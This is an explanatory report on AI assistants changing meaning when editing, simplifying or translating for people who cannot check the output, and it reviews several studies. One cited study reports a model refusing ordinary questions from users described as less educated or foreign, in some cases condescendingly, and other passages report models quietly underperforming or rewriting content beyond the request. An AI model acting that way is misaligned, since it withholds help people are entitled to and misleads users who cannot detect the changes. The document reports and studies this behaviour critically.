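# How AI assistants should serve people who cannot check the output

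## Who cannot check an assistant's work, and why

An AI assistant is a program that writes, rewrites, summarises or translates text on request. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use such models, most often for help with writing. Some of them use an assistant because they find reading or writing hard, or because they need a language they do not know. The same difficulty keeps them from checking whether the assistant did what they asked.

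In an invented example, a tenant with dyslexia drafts a message to the landlord, "I might move out in March if the damp isnt fixed", and asks an assistant to correct the spelling. The assistant returns "I will move out in March because the damp has not been fixed". This looks fine to the tenant, who sends it.

The only mistake in the original sentence was the missing apostrophe in "isnt", so a correct edit would have added one character. The assistant also changed "might" to "will" and "if" to "because". These changes turned a possibility into a decision, and a condition the landlord could still meet into a complaint about the past. A landlord who wanted to keep the tenant might have called a builder after reading the original, but might advertise the flat after reading the edited version.

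The tenant here is the *principal*, the person the assistant works for. A *commitment* is something a text asserts or promises, including how certain, how often and how much. The tenant's own sentence made very few. *Meaning drift* is a change in a text's commitments that its author did not ask for, and it can happen during editing, simplifying or translating. Abdulhai and colleagues found that real models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to make only grammar edits.

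### What checking takes

To catch the change, the tenant would have had to read the new sentence accurately, compare it with the old one or with what they had meant, and know enough about renting to see that the difference mattered. Different people have trouble with different steps.

NHS 111 Wales' *Dyslexia* estimates that up to one in ten people in the UK has some degree of dyslexia, a common learning difficulty that causes problems with reading, writing and spelling but doesn't affect intelligence. The International Dyslexia Association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) places difficulties in reading and spelling words, whether in accuracy, speed or both, on a continuum with no set cut-off. Estimates therefore depend on where researchers draw the line, and published rates range from about 5% to 20%, according to *Toward a consensus on dyslexia* by Carroll, Holden and colleagues.

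Some adults with dyslexia have trouble reading accurately. The NHS's *Dyslexia in adults* lists signs such as confusing similar-looking words, like "bell" and "belt", and having to read something several times before it makes sense. But Carroll and colleagues' expert panel agreed that others mainly struggle with fluency and spelling. The invented tenant could well be one of these. "Might" and "will" look nothing alike, and the tenant can probably read both. But finding the swap means comparing two versions slowly, word by word, and the tenant went to the assistant partly to avoid that sort of work.

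The usual workarounds are of limited help. *LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022) interviewed 19 adults with dyslexia about how they write emails. Ten relied on a trusted spell checker, which wouldn't flag "will" in place of "might". Three listened to the message through text-to-speech, which spares them the reading but still requires them to compare from memory. Four asked another person to read the email, which is probably the best check but also gives up the most privacy and requires the most favours.

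Low literacy is a wider category. In *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income countries, defines literacy as accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts to achieve one's goals, develop one's knowledge and take part in society. Its 2023 survey tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that on average 26% scored at or below Level 1, the two lowest bands of the literacy scale. The share ranged from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. Adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and find a piece of information on a page when the question clearly points to it. The OECD's descriptions of the levels first mention comparing and evaluating several pieces of information at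 Level 3.

Few of these adults are unable to read at all. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* looks at a somewhat larger group, the 31% of adults who are weak in literacy or numeracy, and reports how well they did on the simple task of deciding whether a sentence makes sense. An adult in the middle of Level 1 gets about nine in ten of these right. But a reader can do this correctly for every sentence an assistant writes and still miss every change of meaning. In the tenant's letter, "I will move out in March because the damp has not been fixed" makes sense whether or not it is what the tenant meant.

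The OECD then sorts the same adults by speed and accuracy into four groups of roughly equal size. "Fluent" readers are fast and accurate. "Effortful" readers make fewer than two mistakes but take 5.5 seconds or more per sentence, so they can read the assistant's version, but comparing it with the source means reading two texts slowly. "Surface" readers are fast but make more mistakes. They may feel sure the text said something it did not, although the data do not show whether they misread, guessed or were not interested. "Struggling" readers are slow and inaccurate, so they often cannot read the assistant's version well enough to begin checking it.

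Nearly a third of the struggling readers are not native speakers of the test's language, so these groups overlap and the percentages cannot be added together. The two figures indicate how many people might sometimes have trouble with some kinds of text, not how many cannot check a letter.

A person writing in a second language can often read every word of the output and still be unable to judge it. Paraphrasing tools offer several versions of a sentence and leave the choice to the user, which works only if the user can judge them. *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2024) calls this a significant challenge for people with limited English. One participant in *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (2023) could not tell whether a question to an academic adviser sounded polite or rude,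 even when the grammar was right. Another, who wrote about eight emails a day and read many from native speakers, had no trouble picking the right suggestion. The difference seems to be experience of how people use the words, which a dictionary only partly provides.

Someone who does not know any of the target language cannot check a translation by reading it. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in the United States. One, a surgeon, used Google Translate for Spanish because she could recognise a wrong word, but avoided it for languages in which she could not. The paper also describes an error that an earlier team found in translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. The English told the patient to hold the kidney medicine until they had spoken to the kidney doctor, but the Chinese told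 the patient to keep taking it. A nurse who could not read Chinese would have no way to see the error on the page. People commonly try to solve this problem with *backtranslation*, which means translating the text back into the original language and comparing the two versions.

Blind people who use a screen reader, software that speaks the text on the screen, can read a letter, but they have trouble checking an assistant's work against something they cannot see, such as a label, a form or a photograph. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports interviews with 19 blind and low-vision users, one of whom caught a measurement error because they already knew the subject. The paper concludes that people can check best when they already know the answer, but they usually ask when they don't.

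### Lasting limits, and ordinary haste

Many people with no such difficulty also fail to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three quarters of those who answered the question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, knowledge workers named lack of time as one barrier to thinking critically about their work.

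Lack of time, lack of expertise and difficulty reading are different problems. A solicitor who skims the tenant's letter could catch the change from "might" to "will" by slowing down. A fluent reader who knows nothing about tenancies would see the change and could ask someone whether it mattered. Similarly, health workers who ask an assistant about a condition outside their training can read the answer but cannot judge it. A person can find more time or get expert help for the next task, but dyslexia is lifelong and learning a language takes years.

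The distinction is not sharp, however. Extra time does help people who read with effort, and some of what looks like haste is the result of a disability. Blind users in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) had to carry out each step of an AI-generated instruction, listen to the screen reader's feedback and often go back over their steps. Tasks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes or longer.

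Telling people to check the output does not give them the means to do it. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of the university students endorsed verification as part of responsible use, yet they reported less growth in their ability to judge whether output was accurate. One student treated agreement between several AI tools as a check. Kelley's respondents mention comparing output with other sources online. That suits claims about the world, but it can't confirm whether the tenant has decided to move, because no website records that.

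### Why the error looks like success

A misspelling or a clumsy phrase normally suggests that the writer was in a hurry or didn't know the subject well, and a sensible reader then reads more carefully. Language models produce clean grammar whether or not the content is right, so readers don't get this warning when a model makes an error.

Evidence that this affects trust predates today's assistants. In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), participants rated their trust in a translation system as they read its output. One group's output included a fluent but misleading translation. That group's trust fell by only 0.21 points on average, which was not significantly different from the control group's change (p = 0.18). Either people care more about fluency than about accuracy, or accuracy is harder for them to judge. The results fit either explanation, and a null result in a small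 pilot is weak evidence on its own. For someone who cannot read the source language, the difficulty of judging accuracy would be enough to explain why trust barely fell.

A human helper can also show doubt. A relative reading out a blurred label may hesitate, or say that the last digit could be a 3 or an 8. Dey and colleagues note that an AI system can deliver a mistake with the same confidence as a correct answer. The tenant had even less reason to suspect a mistake, because the purpose of the request was clean spelling and the sentence that came back looked like exactly that.

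But the tenant knows what they meant to say, which neither the assistant nor an expert in housing law knows. If the assistant had said aloud, "Your letter now says you have decided to leave. Have you?", the tenant could have answered at once. NHS 111 Wales lists understanding spoken information but having difficulty with written information among the signs of dyslexia, so the tenant's difficulty may be more in reading the letter than in judging what it says. Some of the participants in a study by Goodman and colleagues used their knowledge of what they meant when they tried an experimental email tool. One had written to tell a person that they would not be getting an invitation, and the tool proposed the subject line "Invitation to" followed by that person's name. He saw that he meant "quite the opposite".

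This advantage covers only texts the user wrote. If the tenant asks for a simpler version of a notice from the landlord, the assistant must preserve the landlord's meaning, and the tenant can check the result only against the difficult original. In translation, the user knows what they meant but cannot tell whether the translation says it.

### Words for reliance and error

Sending the altered letter is a case of *over-reliance*, which means accepting output that is wrong. The term does not imply carelessness, since a person can over-rely even after checking as thoroughly as they can. If the assistant had added only the apostrophe, and the tenant had distrusted it and sent the misspelt original, that would be *under-reliance*, which means rejecting output that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Simple rules are not enough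 to achieve this. Many of the blind users whom Dey and colleagues interviewed used AI for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails and went to a person for financial or medical matters. Dey and colleagues object that this assumes the user can tell beforehand which exchanges will matter. The tenant could not tell, because the question seemed to be about spelling.

*Calibration* is how closely confidence, whether stated by the assistant or felt by the user, matches how often the output is right. If an assistant is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the corrections it calls 90% certain are right.

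The *detection rate* is the share of the assistant's errors that a given person notices without help. It depends as much on the person and the kind of error as on the assistant, and it can matter more than the assistant's own accuracy. If an assistant makes an error in a share *e* of letters, and the user notices a share *d* of those errors, then *e* × (1 − *d*) of the letters go out with an unnoticed error. In a hypothetical case where an assistant gets 2% of letters wrong, a user who notices 90% of the errors sends 2 bad letters in every thousand, while a user who notices 10% sends 18.

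A *flag* is a notice to the user that a particular change may have altered the meaning, like the spoken question about leaving. Researchers have to know where the errors are to measure a detection rate or test whether flags help, so they often use a *planted error*, a known error put into a text to see who or what catches it. In *sandwiching*, people who cannot judge a task supervise a model as it does the task, and experts then score the result.

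These terms make it easier to state the questions that the tenant's letter raises. How often do assistants cause meaning drift, and how much of it do the people affected notice? If developers train models on users' approval, and users approve of errors they cannot see, does training make those errors more common? Can software detect a change of meaning, and which changes should it flag, given that each flag takes a slow reader time to read? It is also unclear what a person can safely do with a translation they cannot read, how they could learn how far to trust the assistant, and how developers should test an assistant with people who cannot check its answers. People also disagree about how far an assistant should adapt to a user's difficulties.

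## What dyslexic, second-language and low-literacy users receive and can check

The way a person writes can affect how well an assistant answers. People who find spelling hard send misspelt requests, and people with limited English use a small vocabulary. If models answer such requests less well, the people least able to spot mistakes also receive more of them. In the formula *e* × (1 − *d*), their difficulty with language would raise the assistant's error rate *e* as well as lower their own detection rate *d*.

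### How the wording of a request affects the answer

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, compared answers to the same request written at several levels of English. They took real users' Chinese prompts for writing tasks, such as drafting an email or editing a text, and had a model translate each one into English at a chosen level. The levels ran from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five scales from a rubric for marking second-language essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting). In one case the best version begins "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates", and the weakest begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

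The dataset, FABLE, holds 190,911 English versions. Zhou and colleagues tested 34 open-weight models, ranging from 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, on a random sample of 5,000. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, graded every answer from 1 to 5, including its own. It had a clean translation of each request, so it could judge the answer against what the user had wanted.

Misspellings and grammar mistakes in requests hardly carried over into the replies, but the replies were worse overall. Each extra point for a request's content, mechanics, vocabulary or grammar went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply, and content and mechanics made more difference than the other two. The calculation left out organisation, which overlapped too much with the other scales. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effects add up, a request at level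 1 on all four scales would get a reply about 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than a request at level 4.

A user would have trouble noticing this loss, because correct spelling in the reply makes the misspelt request seem harmless. The tenant's letter would have the apostrophe in the right place, but nothing in it would show that a better speller might have received a better letter.

Zhou and colleagues also found that requests with a narrow vocabulary or loose organisation got replies with the same weaknesses. This result comes from only three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). Whether such mirroring does harm depends on who will read the reply. Plain words may suit a user with limited English who asks for an explanation, but they are a handicap in a job application meant to sound fluent. The same analysis linked better grammar and spelling in the request to *lower* ratings of the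 reply. This odd result probably means that the scales overlap too much to separate their effects.

Another reason for caution is that a model wrote the weak English, always from a Chinese original, so the mistakes may differ from those of real learners and certainly differ from those of dyslexic writers. The grading model's scores also correlated only moderately (0.55) with the average of two human raters on 100 replies. The instructions for the lowest content level called for ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", so some weak requests may have lacked information as well as fluency. However, human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, and the score depended little on the level. The experiment covered only the first reply. Users can ask again, but they will probably keep the first reply if they cannot see that it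 is poor.

### Misspellings that are real words

People with dyslexia often write one real word in place of another, such as "form" for "from". *Lost in Translation* (Price and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that these substitutions make up 17% of dyslexic people's writing errors. Mainstream spell checkers often miss them because each word is spelled correctly.

Price and Wu tested how these errors affect machine translation. In August 2024 they translated English sentences from a standard test set into French, using the translation services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and GPT-3.5, the language model then widely used in ChatGPT. They then added three kinds of dyslexic-style error to the English and translated it again. The first kind swapped letters that look or sound alike. The second swapped words that sound the same, such as "won" for "one". The third swapped words using a list of about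 6,000 pairs that people with dyslexia are likely to confuse. In one altered sentence, "The gas tax is just knot sustainable", "knot" replaces "not", the word the meaning depends on.

Price and Wu measured the *word error rate*, which is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the system's translation into a reference translation, divided by the length of the reference. On clean English it was already 0.404 for Google, 0.411 for Microsoft, 0.425 for Amazon and 0.448 for GPT-3.5. The measure counts any departure from the reference, and a sentence usually has several good translations, so these rates don't mean that 40% of the words were wrong. The increase when the English contains errors matters more. The rate rose steadily with the share of altered words, fastest for words that sound the same and slowest for swapped letters, but Price and Wu plot the increases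 without giving figures. They concentrate on texts with 10% to 20% of words altered, which matches an earlier sample of real dyslexic writing.

Automatic measures of meaning fell less than measures of wording, but the difference between clean text and text with 20% of words altered was still statistically significant.

When a swapped letter turned "American Civil Liberties Union" into "American Cavil Liberties Union", Google and Microsoft copied "Cavil" into the French, where a reader might guess it was a slip. GPT-3.5 handled errors better overall, but it turned "The technology is there to do ti" into a grammatical French sentence about technology hitting something head on, which gives the reader much less reason to suspect a mistake.

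To check the result on real writing, Price and Wu collected 170 sentences from a dyslexia forum on Reddit and corrected them by hand, which changed 15.3% of the words. All four systems translated the originals differently from the corrected versions. Amazon's translations changed most in meaning, and GPT-3.5's changed most in wording. The forum posts had fewer spelling mistakes than dyslexic children's handwriting in earlier research, probably because many writers had already used a spell checker.

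GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would make such mistakes. However, the much newer models in Zhou and colleagues' study still gave worse answers to badly spelt requests. Price and Wu chose not to tell GPT-3.5 that the writer had dyslexia, although this might have helped, arguing that people who already find language tasks hard should not also have to learn how to write prompts. They also suggest that users with dyslexia may find changes of meaning harder to notice, but they tested no users.

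### What the model reads about the user

In the experiments described so far, the models could respond only to the request itself. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, kept the questions the same but put a short biography of the person asking before each one, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 on school science, and compared the answers with those the models gave without a biography.

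On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated users, Llama was less accurate mainly for less educated users who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small drops were not significant. Accuracy fell most when the user's biography combined little education with limited English.

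Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when given no user biography. The other two models rarely refused anyone. Claude explained one refusal by saying that the terminology seemed outside the user's "life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those Claude gave less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other models.

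These models are long out of date, and the set-up exaggerates the problem because few people give a biography before asking a science question. A model wrote most of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge lean towards caricature. The closest everyday equivalent is an assistant's memory feature, which stores facts about the user and brings them into later conversations. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Reusens and others that found models perform differently on native and non-native prompts. Their own results are consistent with this, but their experiment is not a replication because they varied the request and gave the model no biography.

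Users can see when an assistant refuses to answer, but a less accurate answer is much harder to notice because they can't compare it with other users' answers. Whether the gap in accuracy does harm therefore depends on how well each user can judge an answer alone.

### What adults with dyslexia noticed in rewritten emails

Goodman and colleagues interviewed the 19 adults with dyslexia mentioned earlier as part of a test of LaMPost, their experimental email editor built on LaMDA, an early Google language model. Participants spent about 25 minutes writing a real email with it. The editor could summarise each paragraph, propose a subject line, suggest changes, or rewrite a passage on instruction, for example to make it more formal.

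Participants liked rewriting best, but 13 of the 19 complained that its results were inaccurate or full of noise. One man's rewrite mentioned "that nice patio you were telling me about", though his email had said nothing about a patio. He removed it, but wondered whether he would catch the next error. Another participant had written to a friend about local schools, and the rewrite added a claim that the participant had posted on Facebook. The participant never used Facebook and found this unsettling, but then began to think it would be a good place to ask. Two people noticed that rewrites had dropped important details.

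Somebody caught all of these errors. The patio and the Facebook post were easy to recognise because they were false statements about the writer's own life. Tone was harder to check, and one participant said that professional, casual and romantic versions of the same statement would "all look exactly the same to me". If the system offered to make a sentence more businesslike, he said, "I'm going to accept whatever you're offering me."

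The interviews show what kinds of error some people can notice, but not what share of errors they catch. The software logged every suggestion and every acceptance, but Goodman and colleagues do not report how many accepted passages contained mistakes. Fourteen participants felt at least partly confident writing emails with the system, and the average rating for feeling in control was 5.58 out of 7. Both figures describe how people felt, so neither would fall if someone sent an email containing an error they had not seen.

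The number of choices was also a problem. LaMPost offered up to 15 versions of a passage because people with dyslexia had asked, in earlier interviews, for several options so that the final decision would stay with them. Twelve participants objected to the amount of reading, and most wanted far fewer options, with suggestions of three to five. But some found a long list necessary because most of the options were wrong and they had to search for a good one. A more accurate model could ease this trade-off by offering a shorter list.

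More accurate systems carry a different risk. Goodman and colleagues warn that users with dyslexia who come to trust a system may examine each result less carefully. When LaMDA wrote nonsense, people were reminded to check its output. A current assistant writes a good email nearly every time, so users get few such reminders and may be less prepared for the occasional bad email.

### Whether aids help second-language writers choose

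The 15 non-native speakers interviewed for *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* had a similar problem with tone. Six found it hard to accept a paraphrase because they could not judge its nuance and worried that it had changed their meaning. One knew that "apply for leave" could refer to a holiday but feared his boss might think he was resigning.

The participants had worked out their own ways of checking. Eight looked up phrases in dictionaries or other texts written by people. Others counted search results or looked at how often a phrase appeared in books. Two watched English lessons on YouTube and judged the lessons' reliability by signs such as the subscriber count. These methods can show that English speakers use an expression, but not that it says what the writer means. "Apply for leave" would pass all these checks, and the boss might still misunderstand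 it. Seven people said they had given up on getting a fully satisfactory result.

Kim and colleagues then built a tool to help people judge paraphrases and tested it with 22 Korean-speaking university students, who rated their own English from elementary to upper intermediate. The tool offered four paraphrases of whatever text the student selected, with five buttons beside them that gave more information. Each student wrote one email in an academic setting, such as asking a professor to correct a grade.

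| Aid | What it showed | Average share of paraphrasing occasions on which students used it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Each paraphrase in Korean | 56% |
| Score | A percentage that rewarded keeping the meaning while changing the wording | 46% |
| Explanation | A note on tone and suitable contexts, written by a model | 37% |
| Frequency | How often a phrase occurs in a large collection of published English | 11% |
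| Example sentences | Sentences from newspapers, magazines and journals | 8% |

Students opened at least one aid about three quarters of the times they asked for paraphrases. Those with weaker English used more aids, with an average of 2.4 for elementary users and 1.17 for upper-intermediate ones. Students typically glanced at the scores and translations to narrow down the list, then read the explanations for the remaining paraphrases. They trusted the example sentences most because they came from known publications, but used them least because reading more English was slow. They trusted the score least, but six used it to break ties.

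One student noticed that accepting a suggestion and then paraphrasing it again raised the score, and repeated this until sentences scored well, often above 90. But the score compared each new paraphrase with the text the student had just submitted, which was itself a paraphrase. Each step could therefore take a sentence a little further from the first draft, and the score would not measure the total change.

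The students became more confident. On average, they rated their agreement that they could select better suggestions with the aids than alone at 4.45 out of 5. It is much less clear whether they actually did. Kim and colleagues used software to score grammar and fluency before and after paraphrasing. In the 100 sentences for which students used aids, grammar errors fell from 0.44 to 0.13 per sentence and the fluency score rose from 67.57 to 93.72. In the 12 sentences without aids, errors fell from 0.25 to 0.18 per sentence and the fluency score fell from 89.15 to 84.62.

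The students chose when to use the aids, so the large apparent benefit may partly reflect which sentences they used them on. Those sentences started out much worse and had more room to improve. Twelve sentences are also too few for a useful comparison, and Kim and colleagues call for more research. A fair test would assign the aids to sentences at random.

Even such a test would need to measure meaning, which neither score does. One student wrote "I need your help and feedback" and accepted "I would appreciate your assistance and opinion". The new sentence is more formal and polite, as Kim and colleagues say, but it leaves out that the student *needs* anything, so a busy professor might reasonably put the request off. Another student's "mistake" became a "miscalculation", which is a more specific claim. Both students may have intended these changes, but the scores would have been just as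 high if they had not.

Several students deferred to the tool because they thought its English was better than theirs. It probably was, but the students, like the tenant, were the better judges of what they had meant to say.

### When an easier text loses information

In *Beyond Simplification* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested how well dyslexic adults could find information in two exam-style history texts and in rewritten versions of them. Readers answered questions about the text, then rated on seven-point scales how much effort it took and how willing they would be to use that version. Twenty people read each version of each text. The table gives a range where the results for the two texts differ.

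| Version | Correct answers | Time (seconds) | Effort (lower is easier) | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 66–72% | 293–294 | 6.4 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Original wording with a clearer layout | 84% | 266–268 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Older automatic simplifier | 18–22% | 68–69 | 6.7–6.8 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Commercial dyslexia-support chatbot | 58–62% | 93–95 | 1.5 | 4.8–4.9 |
| Yu and colleagues' own system | 94–96% | 168 | 1.2–1.3 | 6.8–6.9 |

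Readers found the commercial chatbot's version far easier than the original and took about a third of the time, but they got fewer answers right. Yu and colleagues attribute this to information that the tool had removed. Readers were still much more willing to use this version than the original. Perhaps they did not notice the loss, or they noticed and thought it worth accepting to save more than three minutes. The experiment cannot show which, because nobody asked the readers whether anything was missing.

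The older simplifier removed much more, and readers rated its text hard and unappealing, so readers do seem to react when a text is badly damaged. The commercial version is more worrying in this respect. It had lost less but read well, so someone going by how easy the text felt would have had no reason to go back to the original.

The pilot is small, it used only two texts, and Yu and colleagues designed the system that performed best. On one text, the commercial version scored only 4 percentage points below the original, a gap that could easily be chance with so few readers. The 14-point gap on the other text is more suggestive of a real difference. The good result for a clearer layout also matters, because spacing and line breaks help readers without giving them new wording to check.

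Yu and colleagues separately interviewed 20 adults who reported dyslexia-related reading difficulties, and found a recurring view that AI support is useful only when people can check its output. The pilot did not test whether readers could do that. *DysLexLens* (Rezazadegan, Kia and colleagues, 2026) does not test it either, but offers a method for analysing what dyslexic learners write about AI on Reddit. Rezazadegan and colleagues tried the method on 30 questions and evaluated how well the software's answers matched the posts. It could help to collect experiences that they describe as largely underexamined, but forum posts are self-reports and leave out any errors the writers did not notice.

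Surveys of the wider public have the same limit. Most respondents in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they check AI output, but such reports do not show how many errors people find.

### Adults with low literacy

None of these studies specifically recruited adults with low literacy. Kim and colleagues tested university students. Most of Goodman and colleagues' participants wrote emails every day and felt confident doing so. The less educated users in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment were fictional, and having little education is not the same as having difficulty reading.

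Results for people with dyslexia may not apply to people with low literacy either. The specialists Yu and colleagues consulted said that dyslexic readers often understand sophisticated vocabulary and mainly need more time and a clearer structure. Someone with low literacy may not know the words. A clearer structure would then help less, and it would be harder to avoid simplifying the wording, which risks losing information.

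Speaking a request to an assistant avoids spelling mistakes, but it does not widen the speaker's vocabulary or put the request in a clearer order, and both of these also affected the answer in Zhou and colleagues' results. Dictation also introduces errors. Six of the people who tested LaMPost relied on dictation for emails, but others had given it up because of errors, and one said that it made slightly more mistakes than his own typing. When dictation software gets a word wrong, it usually writes another real word, correctly spelled. These mistakes resemble the sound-alike errors that did the most damage in Price and Wu's tests, and a person who dictates because reading is hard is likely to have trouble finding them on the screen.

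## How edits and simplifications change what a text says

An assistant can change a text's meaning even when the request is clear and correctly spelt. The table lists the two changes from the tenant's letter, then six others that an assistant might make in invented letters to the same landlord.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | I might move out in March. | I will move out in March. |
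| Cause | I might move out if the damp isn't fixed. | I might move out because the damp has not been fixed. |
| Frequency | The heating sometimes cuts out. | The heating keeps cutting out. |
| Quantity | There is mould on part of one wall. | There is mould on the walls. |
| Negation | I have not agreed to the new rent. | I have now agreed to the new rent. |
| Scope | The back bedroom is too damp to use. | The flat is too damp to use. |
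| Stance | I would rather stay. | There are reasons to stay and reasons to go. |
| Tone | Please could you send someone to look? | You need to send someone to look. |

Every sentence on the right is good English, but most would change what the landlord does. A landlord who reads that the tenant has agreed to the new rent will start charging it.

A change in tone may or may not change the meaning. If a stiffer or politer sentence commits the writer to the same things as the original, only the style is different. If a request turns into a demand, however, that is meaning drift. One edit can also cause more than one kind of drift. For example, calling the whole flat too damp to use widens the complaint and exaggerates the amount of damp.

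### Why correct sentences change too

A language model asked to correct a letter normally writes the whole letter again, whereas a spell checker replaces one word and leaves the rest alone. The model produces the new letter one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next, given the original letter, the instruction and what it has already written, and picks one of the likelier ones. To keep a sentence as it was, the model must reproduce every word of it. Models are very good at copying, but nothing in this process prevents them from changing words that needed no correction.

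One change can also lead to another. Once the model has written "I will move out in March", a reason fits better than a condition, so "because" may become more likely than it was with the tenant's own wording.

Small risks add up over a long text. Suppose a council notice makes 40 commitments and an assistant has a 99% chance of preserving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of preserving all 40 is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about a third of such notices would contain at least one change. The numbers are invented, and real errors probably cluster, but an assistant can get nearly everything right and still often return an altered document.

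### How people and models revised the same essays

Any revision changes a text, so a fair test has to compare a model's changes with those the writer would have made. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on every draft, and the students revised their own work. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They used five kinds of instruction: revise the essay, make a "minimal" edit, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand its ideas.

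They compared the drafts with the revisions in several ways. One measure, *word-distribution divergence*, shows how much the vocabulary has changed. If *P* and *Q* are the fractions of the old and new texts that a word makes up, and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*), summed over all the words. It is 0 when every word makes up the same fraction of both texts and 1 when the texts have no words in common. Between "I might move out" and "I will move out" it is 0.25, because one word in four differs.

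*Embedding shift* is meant to track changes in meaning more closely. A separate model, an encoder, turns each text into a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts with similar content get nearby positions, so the distance between draft and revision indicates how much the content has changed.

The students' own revisions typically diverged from their drafts by 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the drafts least of the three models, averaged 0.476 for general revisions made with the expert's comments, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions exceeded 0.7. On the embedding map, the students' essays moved short distances in different directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction. The models' revisions also used 40–60% fewer pronouns, which fits a shift from personal experience towards impersonal argument.

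The "minimal" edits seem to have been extensive. With the comments, their average divergence was between 0.57 and 0.62, and Claude Haiku replaced more of the vocabulary than it did in a general revision. The instruction behind this result was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," so a model that rewrote the whole essay did what it was told. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models edit when someone asks for only the necessary corrections.

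The grammar instruction, "Revise this essay for grammar", is much closer to the tenant's request, and it produced much smaller changes. On one encoder's map, without the expert's comments, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" edits. On a second encoder's map, which uses a different scale, grammar edits by the three models moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments, but adding the comments raised the shift to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini.

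Some of the comments concerned the essay's claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that received them was given both a grammar instruction and an expert's reasons for changing the argument. Abdulhai and colleagues base their main finding, that grammar edits significantly alter meaning, on edits made with such comments. The tenant sends a letter without comments, so the smaller figures are a better guide to that case.

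### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

Neither measure can prove that a meaning changed. "The landlord owes the tenant money" and "The tenant owes the landlord money" contain the same words, so their divergence is 0. In a 200-word letter, changing the only "might" to "will" gives a divergence of about 0.005, while swapping ten words for harmless synonyms gives about 0.05. A sentence and its opposite can easily have similar embeddings, because they share a subject and most of their words, while a change of style alone can shift an embedding a lot. So a large shift may be harmless, and the tiny average shift for grammar edits does not rule out a few serious errors.

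One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but removed "perhaps" and added that this would hold only until the cars could be introduced efficiently.

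The edit therefore reversed the student's weighing of benefits and drawbacks, removed a hedge and added a condition. It also broke the argument, because benefits that outweigh the drawbacks are a reason to be ready. One sentence earlier, the model had added that the tension would last until production costs fell, which the student had not mentioned. The expert's comments may have prompted some of this. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed conclusions, but for the essays they base this on reading examples rather than counting changes. It remains unclear how often a simple request to correct grammar has this result.

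### When writers draft with a model

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 100 native English speakers in the United States, who wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these 55, 28 didn't use it or used it only lightly, for example to look something up, and the other 27 had it produce much of the text.

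When a model classified the essays by stance, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without a model.

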